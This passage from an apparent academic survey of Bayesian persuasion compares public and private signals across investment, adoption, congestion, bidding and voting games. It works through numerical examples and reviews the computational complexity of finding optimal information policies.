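The string is a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 0.786. At the prior of 0.5, its height is 2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.786 = 1.273, which matches the public program's answer. The game also has mixed equilibria, but they do not help the government because the string passes above them. The government uses two messages: one leaves the firms certain that the state is bad, and the other leaves them 78.6 percent sure that it is good.

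In the mismatching game, by contrast, the public program gives 0, while concavification, which allows the agents to randomise, gives 1/4. There is only one state, so there is no belief to split and the envelope is V itself.

A private policy can match this value too. After any public message that leads to a mixed equilibrium, the principal can do the randomizing itself and privately tell each agent which action to take. Each agent then knows no more about the others' actions than it did in the mixed equilibrium, so it obeys. The value of the best private policy is therefore at least that of the concave envelope, and the comparison between public and private policies holds even if agents can use mixed strategies.

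### Private information first, then a public signal

Concavification requires all agents to hold the same belief. Under a private policy, agents may hold different beliefs, and each also has beliefs about the others' beliefs, so a graph over beliefs about the state is no longer enough. Laurent Mathevet, Jacopo Perego and Ina Taneva extended the method to several agents, and Bergemann and Morris discuss their version as the many-player counterpart of concavification.

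The approach divides a policy into a public part and a purely private part. The public part consists of whatever becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone learns it, everyone knows that everyone has learned it, and so on. The purely private part contains no event that becomes common knowledge, so nothing in it could be replaced by an announcement that sorts the possibilities into separate cases.

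1. For each belief p that the agents might share at the outset, find the best purely private policy. Call its value W(p).
2. Treat W in the same way as V and take its concave envelope at the true prior. This gives the best public signal to send before the private messages.

The principal works out the private part first, although the agents hear the public signal first.

In the investment game with e = −0.1, suppose the firms initially believe the state is good with probability 0.625. In the good state, the government privately tells both firms to invest. In the bad state, it tosses a coin to decide which one to tell. A firm that hears "invest" then believes the state is good with probability 0.625 ÷ (0.625 + 0.1875) = 0.769, which is exactly the belief it needs to be willing to invest. The expected number of investments is 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.625.

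The true prior is 0.5, so the government needs a public signal that sometimes raises the firms' common belief to 0.625. It can announce "nobody should invest" with probability 0.4 when the state is bad and never when it is good. It then makes the announcement 20 percent of the time. The other 80 percent of the time, the belief rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and the government uses the private policy. The overall value is 0.8 × 1.625 = 1.3, the same as before.

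The government can tell everyone when it wants no investment. It only needs to keep secret whether a firm that should invest will be alone, since learning that it will be alone would tell the firm that the state is bad.

Mathevet, Perego and Taneva apply their approach to an organisation in which a manager cares only about what a worker does. The worker cares about what a supervisor does, but the supervisor doesn't care about the worker's action. The manager still has a reason to inform the supervisor, because this lets the manager coordinate the supervisor's behaviour with the worker's, which makes the worker more willing to obey.

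Bergemann and Morris value both forms of concavification mainly for what they show about the structure of the best policy. The two forms do not always help compute that policy unless the problem has some special structure. With several agents, the first step of the method still requires a search over private policies, which can be as hard as the original problem.

### What it costs to compute the best policy

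Both linear programs have an unknown for every combination of state and action vector. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion action vectors, so writing out either program is impractical. Computer scientists ask whether a shortcut can find the best policy in *polynomial time*, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

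The clearest results are for a model that Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko introduced, which has no externalities. Each agent either adopts a product or doesn't, and its payoff depends only on the state and its own choice. The principal's payoff may depend on the whole set of adopters, and it never falls when one more agent adopts.

#### Many states favour private policies

Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, set the two programs for this model side by side. Under a private policy, an agent's obedience depends only on how often it hears "adopt" in each state. If uᵢ(ω) is agent i's gain from adopting in state ω and xᵢ(ω) is the probability that it hears "adopt" there, the condition is

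Σ μ(ω) · xᵢ(ω) · uᵢ(ω) ≥ 0,

which is a single inequality per agent. Inequalities for "don't adopt" are unnecessary, because if an agent would rather adopt when it hears "don't", the principal can simply tell it to adopt. The public program needs an inequality for each agent in each possible set of adopters.

Dughmi and Xu avoid writing out the huge private program by using its *dual*, a companion program with the same optimal value. The dual assigns a number, called a multiplier, to each agent's obedience inequality. Checking a proposed list of multipliers requires finding, for each state, the set of adopters that maximizes the principal's payoff plus the sum of the adopters' given weights, which can be positive or negative. If a computer can solve such problems quickly, it can find the best private policy quickly. Dughmi and Xu also prove the converse, so the two tasks are equally hard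 up to a polynomial factor.

The question is easy when the principal cares only about the number of adopters, because it is enough to compare the results of choosing the k agents with the largest weights, for each possible k. It is also tractable when the principal's payoff is *supermodular*, which means that an extra adopter adds at least as much when more agents have already adopted. In both cases the best private policy takes polynomial time to compute.

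The question is harder when the payoff is *submodular*, so that an extra adopter adds less as the group grows. This is a natural assumption in advertising, where the tenth influencer in the same circle of friends reaches few new people. Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, study this case with two states. In the good state everyone wants to adopt, and the principal recommends adoption to all. In the bad state nobody wants to, and the principal can recommend adoption to agent i with probability at most

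aᵢ = (prior odds of the good state) × (gain from adopting in the good state) ÷ (loss from adopting in the bad state),

or 1 if this is larger. In the example of the prosecutor and the judge, the level is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 3/7, which is the share of innocent defendants whom the investigation incriminates. The remaining problem is to choose a random set of adopters for the bad state that maximises the principal's expected payoff while including each agent i with probability at most aᵢ.

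For submodular payoffs, Babichenko and Barman give a polynomial-time method that guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best possible payoff, or about 63 percent. (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the interaction term in the investment game.) They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard. Dughmi and Xu extend the guarantee to many states, with an arbitrarily small additional loss.

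With two states, Dughmi and Xu get the same 63 percent from a simple policy that, in the bad state, recommends adoption to each agent independently with probability aᵢ. This policy doesn't depend on the principal's payoff function. With more states, a policy that ignores the payoff function can do much worse. Dughmi and Xu construct a case with 101 states in which no such policy achieves more than a tenth of the best payoff.

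Another example shows how much coordination can matter. There are n identical agents, and the state is good with probability 1/(n + 1). Adopting brings each agent +1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state. The principal gets 1 if at least one agent adopts. The best private policy tells everyone to adopt in the good state and one agent, chosen at random, to adopt in the bad state. An agent that hears "adopt" thinks both states equally likely and obeys, so the principal always gets 1. Under a public policy, identical agents all do the same thing, and the principal can persuade them with probability at most 2/(n + 1).

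With nine agents, the best public policy has a value of 0.2 and the best private policy has a value of 1. The policy of independent recommendations has a value of about 0.69, because in the bad state sometimes no agent adopts and sometimes several do when one would be enough. As the number of agents grows, this value falls towards 0.63.

Public policies are also much harder to compute when there are many states. If the principal wants to maximise the share of agents who adopt, it can deal with each agent separately when messages are private, but Dughmi and Xu prove that with public messages it is NP-hard even to approximate the best payoff within any constant factor.

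Their proof encodes a problem about networks. Each point of the network stands for both an agent and a state, and all states are equally likely. An agent gains 1/2 from adopting in its own state, loses 1 in the state of any neighbour, and loses a tiny amount in all other states. Two neighbours never both adopt after the same public message, because each would have to consider its own state at least twice as likely as the other's, which is impossible when they share a belief. To find a good public policy, the principal therefore has to divide much of the network into large groups in which no two points are neighbours, which is known to be hard. Private messages remove this difficulty because neighbours no longer need to share a belief.

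#### Few states favour public policies

When there are only a few states, the best public policy can be easier to compute than the best private one. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, shows that the best public policy can then be computed in polynomial time for any payoff function, even one that is hard to maximise directly.

With two states, a common belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and each agent changes its decision at some threshold. The thresholds of n agents divide the interval into at most n + 1 pieces, and the set of adopters stays the same within each piece. A public message can therefore produce at most n + 1 of the 2^n possible sets of adopters. The principal can list these sets and solve a small linear program.

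With d states, each agent's point of indifference becomes a plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) that cuts through the space of beliefs. The number of pieces grows roughly as n to the power d, which is manageable when d is small and fixed but soon becomes unmanageable as d increases.

Xu needs to rule out certain coincidences in the agents' payoffs. If all agents are identical and exactly indifferent at the prior, the principal can break ties however it likes. Any set of adopters is then possible, and choosing the best one is as hard as maximising the payoff function. Small random changes to the payoffs remove such coincidences with probability 1.

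The table summarizes the results so far. "Fast" means that an exact solution can be computed in polynomial time, assuming, for public policies, that there are no coincidences of this kind.

| Principal's payoff | Number of states | Best public policy | Best private policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermodular, or depends only on the number of adopters | Few | Fast | Fast |
| Supermodular, or depends only on the number of adopters | Many | NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor | Fast |
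| Submodular | Few | Fast | About 63 percent guaranteed; more is NP-hard |
| Submodular | Many | NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor | About 63 percent guaranteed; more is NP-hard |

The hardness results in the table describe the worst case within each class. A payoff equal to the share of adopters belongs to all of these classes, so the same result for public policies appears twice.

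Public policies also become easier to compute if agents tolerate small losses. Suppose that an agent follows a recommendation whenever doing so lowers its payoff by at most a small fixed amount, and that the principal's payoff is submodular and doesn't depend on the state. Xu gives a method that comes as close as desired to the best public payoff, although its running time rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks. With the same tolerance, the corresponding problem for private policies remains NP-hard even with two states. If the tolerance has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of agents, the public problem becomes hard again.

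Xu also considers a weaker kind of obedience, in which an agent decides once and for all whether to use the app or ignore it. A driver then uses the app if it helps her on average, even if some of its recommendations are bad for her. Under this condition, finding the best public policy is as hard as maximising the principal's payoff minus a fixed amount for each adopter. The difficulty of finding the best private policy depends on a very similar problem.

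#### Externalities and partial secrecy

With externalities, the best public policy can be hard to compute even when there are only two agents. Xu recounts earlier results on zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best public policy in these games.

Shaki and colleagues call private persuasion without externalities trivial, since the principal can persuade the agents one by one. This is true only if the principal's payoff is a sum over agents. Babichenko and Barman's hardness result applies to a model without externalities, where the problem is hard only because the principal's payoff depends on which agents adopt together. For problems with externalities, Shaki and colleagues' 2025 article gives polynomial-time methods when the number of agent types,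 the number of actions and the maximum number of agents who can deviate together are all fixed.

The newest results concern arrangements between fully public and fully private recommendations. Zabarnyi (2026, *Designing Information in a Forest*) studies organisations in which each manager sees everything their subordinates see. There are two states and two actions, and again no externalities. In one example, the states are equally likely and the principal needs at least two of three agents to act. One agent acts if they believe the good state has probability at least 1/2, and the other two require at least 2/3.

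With private messages, the principal always succeeds. It tells the first agent nothing, and in the bad state it persuades exactly one of the other two. If the three agents form a chain of command with the first at the top, the principal succeeds only 3/4 of the time, which a public announcement could also achieve. If the first agent supervises the other two, who cannot see each other's messages, the principal succeeds 5/6 of the time.

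Zabarnyi shows that the best policy for such hierarchies still takes polynomial time to compute when the principal's payoff depends only on the number of adopters or is a sum over agents. With supermodular payoffs, the problem is easy under fully private messages but NP-hard for these hierarchies, even when the organisation consists of separate chains of three people. If the hierarchy need not have this branching form and an agent may have any number of supervisors who don't see each other's messages, the problem is NP-hard in general, even when the payoff depends only on the number of adopters.

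## Telling from the payoffs whether private recommendations will help

Solving both linear programs always settles whether a private policy beats a public one, but checking the payoffs can often settle it sooner. Private recommendations help only if some agent would obey a recommendation when shown it alone but refuse it after seeing the full list. Such lists arise when agents need different amounts of convincing, when the principal wants agents to act separately, or when agents would rather not do what the others do. Any one of these conditions can be enough, and the first two require no externalities.

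### Agents who need different amounts of convincing

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Ana adopts it if she believes it is good with probability at least 0.6, and Ben needs a probability of at least 0.75. Neither cares what the other does. The principal gets 1 for each adopter.

With private messages, the principal recommends the product to both whenever it is good. When it is bad, the principal can recommend it to Ana with probability 2/3, because her belief that it is good after hearing "adopt" is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6. The same calculation gives 1/3 for Ben. The expected number of adopters is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (2/3 + 1/3) = 1.5.

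A public message gives Ana and Ben the same belief. The principal can raise that belief to 0.75 with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2/3, and both then adopt, for an average of 1.333 adopters. It could instead raise the belief to 0.6 with probability 5/6, but then only Ana adopts, for an average of 0.833. Mixing the two messages doesn't help. Any message strong enough to persuade Ben raises Ana's belief above the 0.6 she needs, and the excess gains the principal nothing.

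The principal can run the private policy with a single die. When the product is bad, the principal sends "adopt" to both agents on a roll of 1 or 2, to Ana only on a 3 or 4, and to nobody on a 5 or 6. The recommendations are *nested*, meaning that Ana hears "adopt" whenever Ben does.

If the principal announced the list, Ana would refuse on "Ana only", because it comes up only when the product is bad. Both agents would still follow "Both adopt", since it leaves them 75 percent sure that the product is good. The average would drop from 1.5 to 1.333, the same as under the best public policy.

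To tailor private recommendations, the principal also has to know how sceptical each agent is. If it asked, Ana would claim to be as sceptical as Ben, because the messages he receives are more reliable and therefore more useful to her. *Information Design with Competing Receivers* (Asseyer and Ravindran, 2025) cites a related 2017 result by Kolotilin and colleagues that public information is optimal when agents make independent yes-or-no decisions and have private information about their own type.

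### A principal who needs only one adopter

Now suppose each agent adopts if they believe the product is good with probability at least 0.625, and the principal gets a payoff of 1 if at least one of them adopts. The product is again equally likely to be good or bad.

When the product is good, the principal recommends it to both agents. When it is bad, the principal tosses a coin and recommends it to one of them. An agent that hears "adopt" believes the product is good with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. That is above 0.625, so the agent strictly prefers to obey, and the principal always gets at least one adopter. The best public policy raises the common belief to 0.625 with the highest possible probability, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8.

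The agents have identical payoffs here, so the gain comes entirely from how the principal correlates their recommendations. In the bad state, the principal can recommend "adopt" to each agent with probability at most 0.375 ÷ 0.625 = 0.6.

| Link between the two recommendations in the bad state | Probability of at least one adopter overall |
|---|---|
| Both hear "adopt" or neither does | 0.8 |
| Independent | 0.92 |
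| As little overlap as possible | 1 |

When the product is good, both agents gain from adopting, and each agent's gain makes up for its own risk of adopting a bad product. The principal can therefore use the good state to persuade each agent separately. The private policy can succeed with certainty as long as the threshold is no higher than 2/3. At a threshold of 0.7, it succeeds with probability 0.929, compared with 0.714 for the public policy. The effect grows with the number of agents, which is why the gap was so wide in the nine-agent example from Dughmi and Xu.

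### What is known without externalities

*Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies this kind of adoption problem in general and describes the best private policy for two kinds of principal.

A supermodular payoff favours large groups of adopters, so the best policy makes the recommendations to adopt coincide as much as possible. With two states, the principal does this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 in the bad state and recommending adoption to every agent whose limit aᵢ, which Babichenko and Barman call its persuasion level, is above that number. Arieli and Babichenko extend this result to more than two states and to agents with externalities.

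The second kind of principal has a submodular payoff that depends only on the number of adopters, so it wants this number to vary as little as possible. Suppose there are two states and three agents with levels 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2. These add up to 1.5, so in the bad state the principal should have one adopter half the time and two the other half.

It can do this by laying the three levels end to end on a line from 0 to 1.5. It then picks a random point between 0 and 1 and marks both that point and the point 1 further along. Each agent whose stretch of the line contains a mark hears "adopt". This method gives every agent the right probability and always produces one or two adopters.

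Arieli and Babichenko also give a necessary and sufficient condition for a public policy to be optimal. According to an earlier seminar abstract, Arieli's *Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2017), the derivation uses tools from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups divide what they earn together. For two states, a test of this kind follows directly from the private linear program.

#### A test for two states

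Assume that no agent adopts at the prior but every agent can be persuaded, so each level lies strictly between 0 and 1. The principal's payoff depends only on who adopts, never falls when another agent adopts, and is zero if nobody does.

The first case has identical agents and a principal whose payoff depends only on how many of them act. With n agents at level a, the principal can give at most n × a recommendations on average in the bad state. A public policy gives them to all the agents at once, while a private policy can also give them to smaller groups. A public policy is therefore optimal exactly when no smaller group gives the principal a higher payoff per member than the full group does.

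- A principal that gets 1 per adopter passes the test, since every group brings in 1 per member.
- A principal that needs only one of two agents fails it, since one adopter brings in 1 per member and two bring in 1/2. (A majority rule among three fails in the same way, because two votes are enough.)

When agents differ, recommendations to Ana cannot replace recommendations to Ben. The test is then whether one can divide the principal's payoff from full adoption among the agents who are hardest to persuade, so that every group of agents receives at least what the principal would earn from that group alone.

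If such a division exists, a public policy is optimal. In the bad state, the principal's payoff from any set of adopters is at most the sum of their shares. Its expected payoff in that state is therefore at most the sum, over all agents, of each agent's share times the probability that the agent is told to adopt. Only the hardest agents have positive shares, so this sum is at most their level times the payoff from full adoption. A public policy achieves this bound by recommending adoption to everybody in the bad state with probability equal to that level.

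If no such division exists, linear programming duality implies that a private policy does strictly better, provided that the agents are identical or that the principal would be worse off if any one agent dropped out of the full group.

In the example with Ana and Ben, full adoption is worth 2 to the principal. Ben is harder to persuade, so he would have to receive all of it. Ana would then receive nothing, but her adoption alone is worth 1, so the test fails and private messages help.

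If the principal instead benefited only when both agents adopted, Ana adopting alone would give the principal nothing, and the test would succeed. Public and private policies would then each get both agents to adopt with probability 2/3. Asseyer and Ravindran summarise Arieli and Babichenko as finding that public and private policies can be equivalent only if the agents are homogeneous. That wording is slightly too strong, because this case is an exception.

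Arieli and Babichenko also give a condition under which it is optimal to draw each agent's recommendation independently, given the state. Under the assumptions of the test, independent draws produce every possible set of adopters, so they are optimal only if no set is a better use of recommendations than any other. That happens only when the payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each agent.

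### Is public best when the principal wants correlation?

Bergemann and Morris offer a shorter rule, which is that public information is optimal if the principal wants the agents' actions to be perfectly correlated, and private information is optimal otherwise. They distinguish two reasons for wanting correlation. The principal may value it for its own sake, or may want it because it makes agents who like to act together easier to persuade.

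Neither reason applies in the original example with Ana and Ben. The principal cares only about the number of adopters, and neither agent cares what the other does. Private messages are strictly better because the agents have different thresholds. The rule gives the right answer here, but it doesn't take that difference into account.

A small change to the payoffs makes the rule misleading. Suppose the principal gets 1 for one adopter and 3 for two, so it favors joint adoption. The best public policy is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2. The nested private policy is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (1/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1) = 2.167. The principal wants the agents' decisions to be as correlated as possible, but it still gains from private recommendations because it can sometimes persuade Ana when it can't persuade Ben.

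The rule can also predict a gain from private recommendations where there is none. When the agents are identical and the principal wants to maximize the expected number of adopters, correlation has no value to anyone, and the best public policy does as well as the best private one.

Bergemann and Morris derive their rule from games between identical firms, so it doesn't account for differences in thresholds. It is safer to check the best private policy than the principal's preferences. If each agent could infer all the recommendations from its own under that policy, as firms that gain from investing together could, keeping them private doesn't help.

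### Agents who would rather not match

The mismatching game and the investment game with two competing firms showed how secrecy helps when one agent's action makes the same action less attractive to another. A larger investment game shows how much secrecy can help.

#### One informed investor

In *Information Design in Smooth Games*, Smolin and Yamashita (2022) consider N investors who each decide how much to put into a project of uncertain quality. If ω is the quality after costs and a is total investment, then in suitable units each investor earns (ω − a) per unit invested, so the return per unit falls as total investment rises. The principal wants to maximise total profit, (ω − a) × a.

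Each investor's average investment is the mean of ω divided by N + 1 whatever the investors learn, so the principal can't change it. The principal can only shift investment towards good projects and away from bad ones. If it could set investment directly, it would raise total investment by half a unit for every extra unit of quality. When everyone knows the quality, total investment rises by N/(N + 1) per unit, which is too much. When nobody knows it, investment doesn't respond to quality.

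The best policy is to tell one investor everything and the others nothing. The uninformed investors always invest the same amount, and the informed one invests half a unit more for each additional unit of quality, which is exactly the response the principal wants. Smolin and Yamashita prove that this policy is optimal for any number of investors and any distribution of quality. They compare it with how startups give detailed information to a small group of venture capitalists while letting many others invest.

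Let M be the mean of ω and S its variance. Total profit is then

- M² × N/(N + 1)² if nobody is informed,
- (M² + S) × N/(N + 1)² if everybody is,
- M² × N/(N + 1)² + S/4 if one investor is.

Full disclosure is also the best public policy. After any public message, profit is proportional to the square of the investors' common estimate of ω, so the principal wants that estimate to vary as much as possible. The table uses a mean of 10 and a variance of 9.

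| Investors | Nobody informed | Everybody informed (best public policy) | One informed (best private policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.2 | 24.2 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

With two investors, secrecy adds about 1 percent. With a hundred, it triples the profit, because competition wipes out almost everything else.

The figures for large groups assume that investments can be negative, which fits fundraising badly. With ten investors, the informed one takes a negative position whenever ω is below about 8.2, in effect cancelling some of the others' money. An investor who can invest nothing but can't go below zero couldn't do this, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

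Smolin and Yamashita also study a principal that wants to polarise opinion. Each agent tries to predict the state, and the principal wants the predictions to be as far apart as possible. Every public message leads all the agents to the same prediction, which is the worst outcome for the principal. With an even number of agents, the principal does best by telling half of them everything and the other half nothing. The agents are identical and don't affect each other's payoffs, so private messages help only because the principal wants the predictions to differ.

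#### Congestion

Traffic combines two sources of gain because drivers dislike crowded roads and the principal wants to spread drivers out. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025; first published in 2017) shows that well-chosen information can reduce congestion when road conditions are uncertain. Measuring how much of the benefit depends on private messages requires an example that compares the best public policy with the best private one.

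*Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2021) gives an example with two drivers and three roads. One of the first two roads is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The good road costs a driver 0 if she is alone and 1 if both use it. The bad road costs 2. The third road always costs slightly less than 1.2.

| Policy | What the drivers do | Total cost |
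|---|---|---|
| Tell both everything | Both take the good road | 2 |
| Tell both nothing | One takes each of the first two roads | 2 |
| Best public policy | One takes the likelier good road, the other the third road | 1.6 |
| Best private policy | One takes the good road, the other the third road | 1.2 |

The best public message leaves both drivers 80 percent sure which road is good. If they were any surer, the second driver would join the first on it. Under the private policy, one driver learns which road is good and the other learns nothing. The uninformed driver takes the third road because her expected cost would be 1.5 if she guessed between the first two. Private messages cut the cost by a quarter compared with the best public policy, to the lowest level any arrangement of the two drivers could achieve.

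Zhou and colleagues also show that a computer can find both kinds of policy in polynomial time when the number of roads is fixed. With many roads, getting arbitrarily close to the best public policy is hard, whichever equilibrium the drivers play. They left open how hard it is to find the best private policy, even when nothing about the roads is uncertain.

#### An upper limit on the gain

A principal who wants to minimise the agents' total cost can bound how much private recommendations improve on public ones without solving for any policy. The bound uses the *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any combination of actions could achieve. Nachbar and Xu (2020), in *The Power of Signaling and its Intrinsic Connection to the Price of Anarchy*, prove that the cost under the best public policy is at most the cost under the best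 private policy multiplied by the highest price of anarchy across states.

The proof uses the public policy of telling everyone the state. In each state, this policy's cost is at most the price of anarchy times the lowest possible cost, and no private policy can get below the lowest possible cost. So if selfish behaviour does little harm once everyone knows the state, private recommendations can't do much better than public ones.

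In the two-driver example, the drivers' cost is 2 in either state when they know the state, and the minimum cost is 1.2, so the bound on the ratio of public to private cost is 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67. The actual ratio is 1.6 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.33.

Nachbar and Xu also show that the gap can be as large as the bound allows. Their example has a large population of drivers and three roads. As before, one of the first two roads is good and the other is bad. The good road costs x^α when a fraction x of the drivers use it, the bad road costs 2, and the third road costs 1. Under any public policy the average cost is 1, because drivers crowd onto the more promising of the first two roads until it is no better than the third.

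The best private policy is to tell a randomly chosen fraction of the drivers which road is good and tell the rest nothing. With α = 1, the fraction is half and the average cost falls to 0.75. With α = 10, which keeps the good road fast until it is nearly full, the fraction is about 79 percent and the average cost falls to about 0.28. As α rises further, the cost approaches zero.

Some of their other examples depend on the agents playing the worst equilibrium. In one, the leader of a bank robbery wants the largest total haul and advises two robbers who can crack a safe or grab cash. Private advice secures the best haul, while full public information leads to a much smaller one if the robbers settle on their worst equilibrium. But full public information also has an equilibrium with the best haul, so private advice does no better in this game if the principal can choose the equilibrium, as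 the model has allowed so far.

### Competing bidders

Asseyer and Ravindran study a case where public information is always at least as good as private information. Several agents each make the principal an offer, and the principal accepts at most one. Losing agents get nothing and pay nothing. The principal cares about the offer it accepts, but not about the state. Germany's offshore wind auctions work roughly this way. One agency surveys the seabed and the wind, all bidders see the results, and another agency picks a winner.

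Their proof takes any private policy and replaces it with a public announcement of the offer that would have won. The winning bidder has no reason to withdraw, because it was already willing to have that offer accepted. It can't gain by making an offer that the principal likes less, since a rival is ready to beat it. (If no rival were, the bidder would already have made the worse offer under the private policy.) A bidder may want to make an offer that the principal likes more, but that only helps the principal.

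Their numerical example shows how the principal can gain by publishing the winning offer. The state is good with probability 1/3. The first bidder's offer is worth 2 to the principal and the second bidder's is worth 1. If only the second bidder learns the state, it bids when the state is good and the first never bids, so the principal gets 1/3 on average. If the principal publishes the winning offer, the first bidder learns from it that the state is good and makes a better offer, which raises the principal's average payoff to 2/3.

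Secrecy can help a principal who needs only one adopter, but it doesn't help here, where the principal needs only one offer, because the two cases differ in who gains in the good state. Suppose the principal can accept only one of the two earlier agents with thresholds of 0.625, whose gain in the good state is 0.6 times their loss in the bad one. Only the winner now gains when the state is good, so there is only one agent's gain to offset losses in the bad state. For bidders to break even overall, the principal can find a taker at most 60 percent of the time in the bad state. The principal's overall probability of success is then at most 0.8, the same as under the best public policy.

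Private information may help if the principal's preferences depend on the state. The principal can then tell some bidders what it wants, and their better-targeted offers put pressure on the other bidders. The theorem also assumes that the bidders play the equilibrium the principal likes best.

### A decision table

The rows on adoption assume two states, no externalities, and agents who can be persuaded but wouldn't adopt on the prior alone. All rows assume that the principal can choose the equilibrium.

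| Situation | Does secrecy help? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents; the principal counts adopters or has a supermodular payoff | No | No smaller group brings in more per member than the full group |
| Identical agents; a smaller group brings in more per member than the full group | Yes | One adopter or a bare majority may be enough |
| Agents with different thresholds; the principal needs every one of them | No | The hardest agent to persuade sets the limit under both policies |
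| Agents with different thresholds; every adopter adds to the payoff, even alone | Yes | The principal must know who is easier to persuade |
| The principal wants agents to make different predictions | Yes | Any public message gives them the same belief |
| Identical agents who prefer to match; the principal wants as much adoption as possible | Usually not | See whether the best private policy lets each agent infer the whole list |
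| Agents who prefer not to match | Often | If the principal minimises total cost, the price of anarchy limits the gain |
| Bidders, of whom the principal accepts one at most | No, if the principal's preferences don't depend on the state | With preferences that depend on the state, secrecy may help |

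## Persuading voters with public or private signals

Published results differ on whether a principal gains by persuading voters privately. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, concludes that the principal never gains and may lose. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, find that private messages often help. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, find that public and private messages do equally well if the vote must be unanimous, and that under any other voting rule a principal with private messages can win for certain. These results rest on different assumptions about whether the principal can correlate the voters' signals and how voters think about their own influence, and a single example can reproduce all of them.

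Five voters decide on a proposal that is good with probability 0.3. It passes if at least three vote yes. Each voter gets 1 if a good proposal passes or a bad one fails, and 0 otherwise, so she favours the proposal if she thinks it is good with probability at least 1/2. The principal wants the proposal to pass whether it is good or bad.

### Voters who judge by their own signal

Suppose first that each voter acts as if she alone decided the outcome. The literature calls this *sincere* voting. The best public policy is then the prosecutor's, which always recommends yes to everybody when the proposal is good and does so with probability 3/7 when it is bad. The proposal passes with probability 0.6.

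Three of these five yes votes are enough to pass the proposal. With private messages, the principal can therefore recommend yes to just three randomly chosen voters when the proposal is bad. It does this with probability 5/7 and otherwise recommends no to everybody. Each voter is among the three with probability 3/5, so in the bad state she still hears "yes" with probability 3/7, and her belief after hearing it is still 1/2. The proposal now passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.8.

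In *Information design for weighted voting*, Kerman and Tenev (2024) extend this to voters with unequal numbers of votes, such as shareholders. They prove that when voters judge by their own signal, public communication is optimal if and only if there is a *veto player*, a voter without whom no proposal can pass.

A veto player must vote yes every time the proposal passes, so in the bad state it can pass no more often than she can be persuaded to vote yes. A public message already achieves this maximum. If there is no veto player, the principal can recommend yes to everyone except one voter chosen at random. The proposal still passes, but each voter receives a yes recommendation slightly less often than the proposal passes, so the principal can make these recommendations more often.

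In their example, a chief executive needs four of seven votes for a takeover that is profitable with probability 1/3. A public message wins the vote with probability 2/3, regardless of how the shares are distributed.

| Votes held by each shareholder | Best private policy succeeds with probability |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11/12 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 8/9 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 2/3 |

In the first row, the executive can win over either the large shareholder and any small one, or all four small ones. In the last row, the large shareholder has a veto, and the executive gains nothing by using private signals instead of public ones.

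Kerman and Tenev's abstract extends the rule to voters with different prior beliefs. The extension holds if the veto player is also the hardest to persuade, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a proposal needs the support of Ana, who has a veto, and of either Ben or Carla. In the bad state, the principal can persuade Ana up to 60 percent of the time, and Ben and Carla up to 30 percent each. With public messages, the proposal passes in that state at most 30 percent of the time. With private messages, the principal can persuade Ana and Ben 30 percent of the time and Ana and Carla another 30 percent, so the proposal passes 60 percent of the time.

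### When a yes vote matters only in the bad state

A *strategic* voter considers how her vote would affect the outcome. It has an effect only when she is *pivotal*, meaning that the others' votes are split so that hers decides. In the example, she is pivotal when exactly two of the other four vote yes.

Under the policy with random groups of three, a voter who hears "yes" does better by voting no if the others follow their recommendations. If the proposal is good, the other four all vote yes and it passes whatever she does. If it is bad, exactly two of them vote yes and her vote decides the outcome. Her vote therefore matters only when the proposal is bad. Voting yes gives her an expected payoff of 1/2, because the proposal passes in both states. Voting no gives her 1, because a good proposal still passes and a bad one fails.

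Her belief that the proposal is good is still 1/2, but conditional on being pivotal it is zero. Kerman and colleagues call this a case of the *swing voter's curse*, a term from a 1996 article by Feddersen and Pesendorfer. So the policy worth 0.8 fails obedience once voters take account of each other.

The principal could try to repair the policy by making voters pivotal in the good state too. It recommends yes to a random group of three voters whenever the proposal is good, and with probability 3/7 when it is bad. Every yes vote is then decisive, and a voter told to vote yes is willing to obey because the proposal is good with probability 1/2. But the proposal passes with probability 0.6, no more often than under a public policy.

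The principal does better by ensuring that no vote is ever decisive. When the proposal is good, the principal recommends yes to everybody. When it is bad, the principal recommends yes to four randomly chosen voters with probability 15/28, and no to everybody otherwise. Each voter hears "yes" in the bad state with probability 4/5 × 15/28 = 3/7, so her own signal still justifies a yes vote. If one of the four votes no instead, the other three yes votes still pass the proposal. Overall, the proposal passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 15/28 = 0.675.

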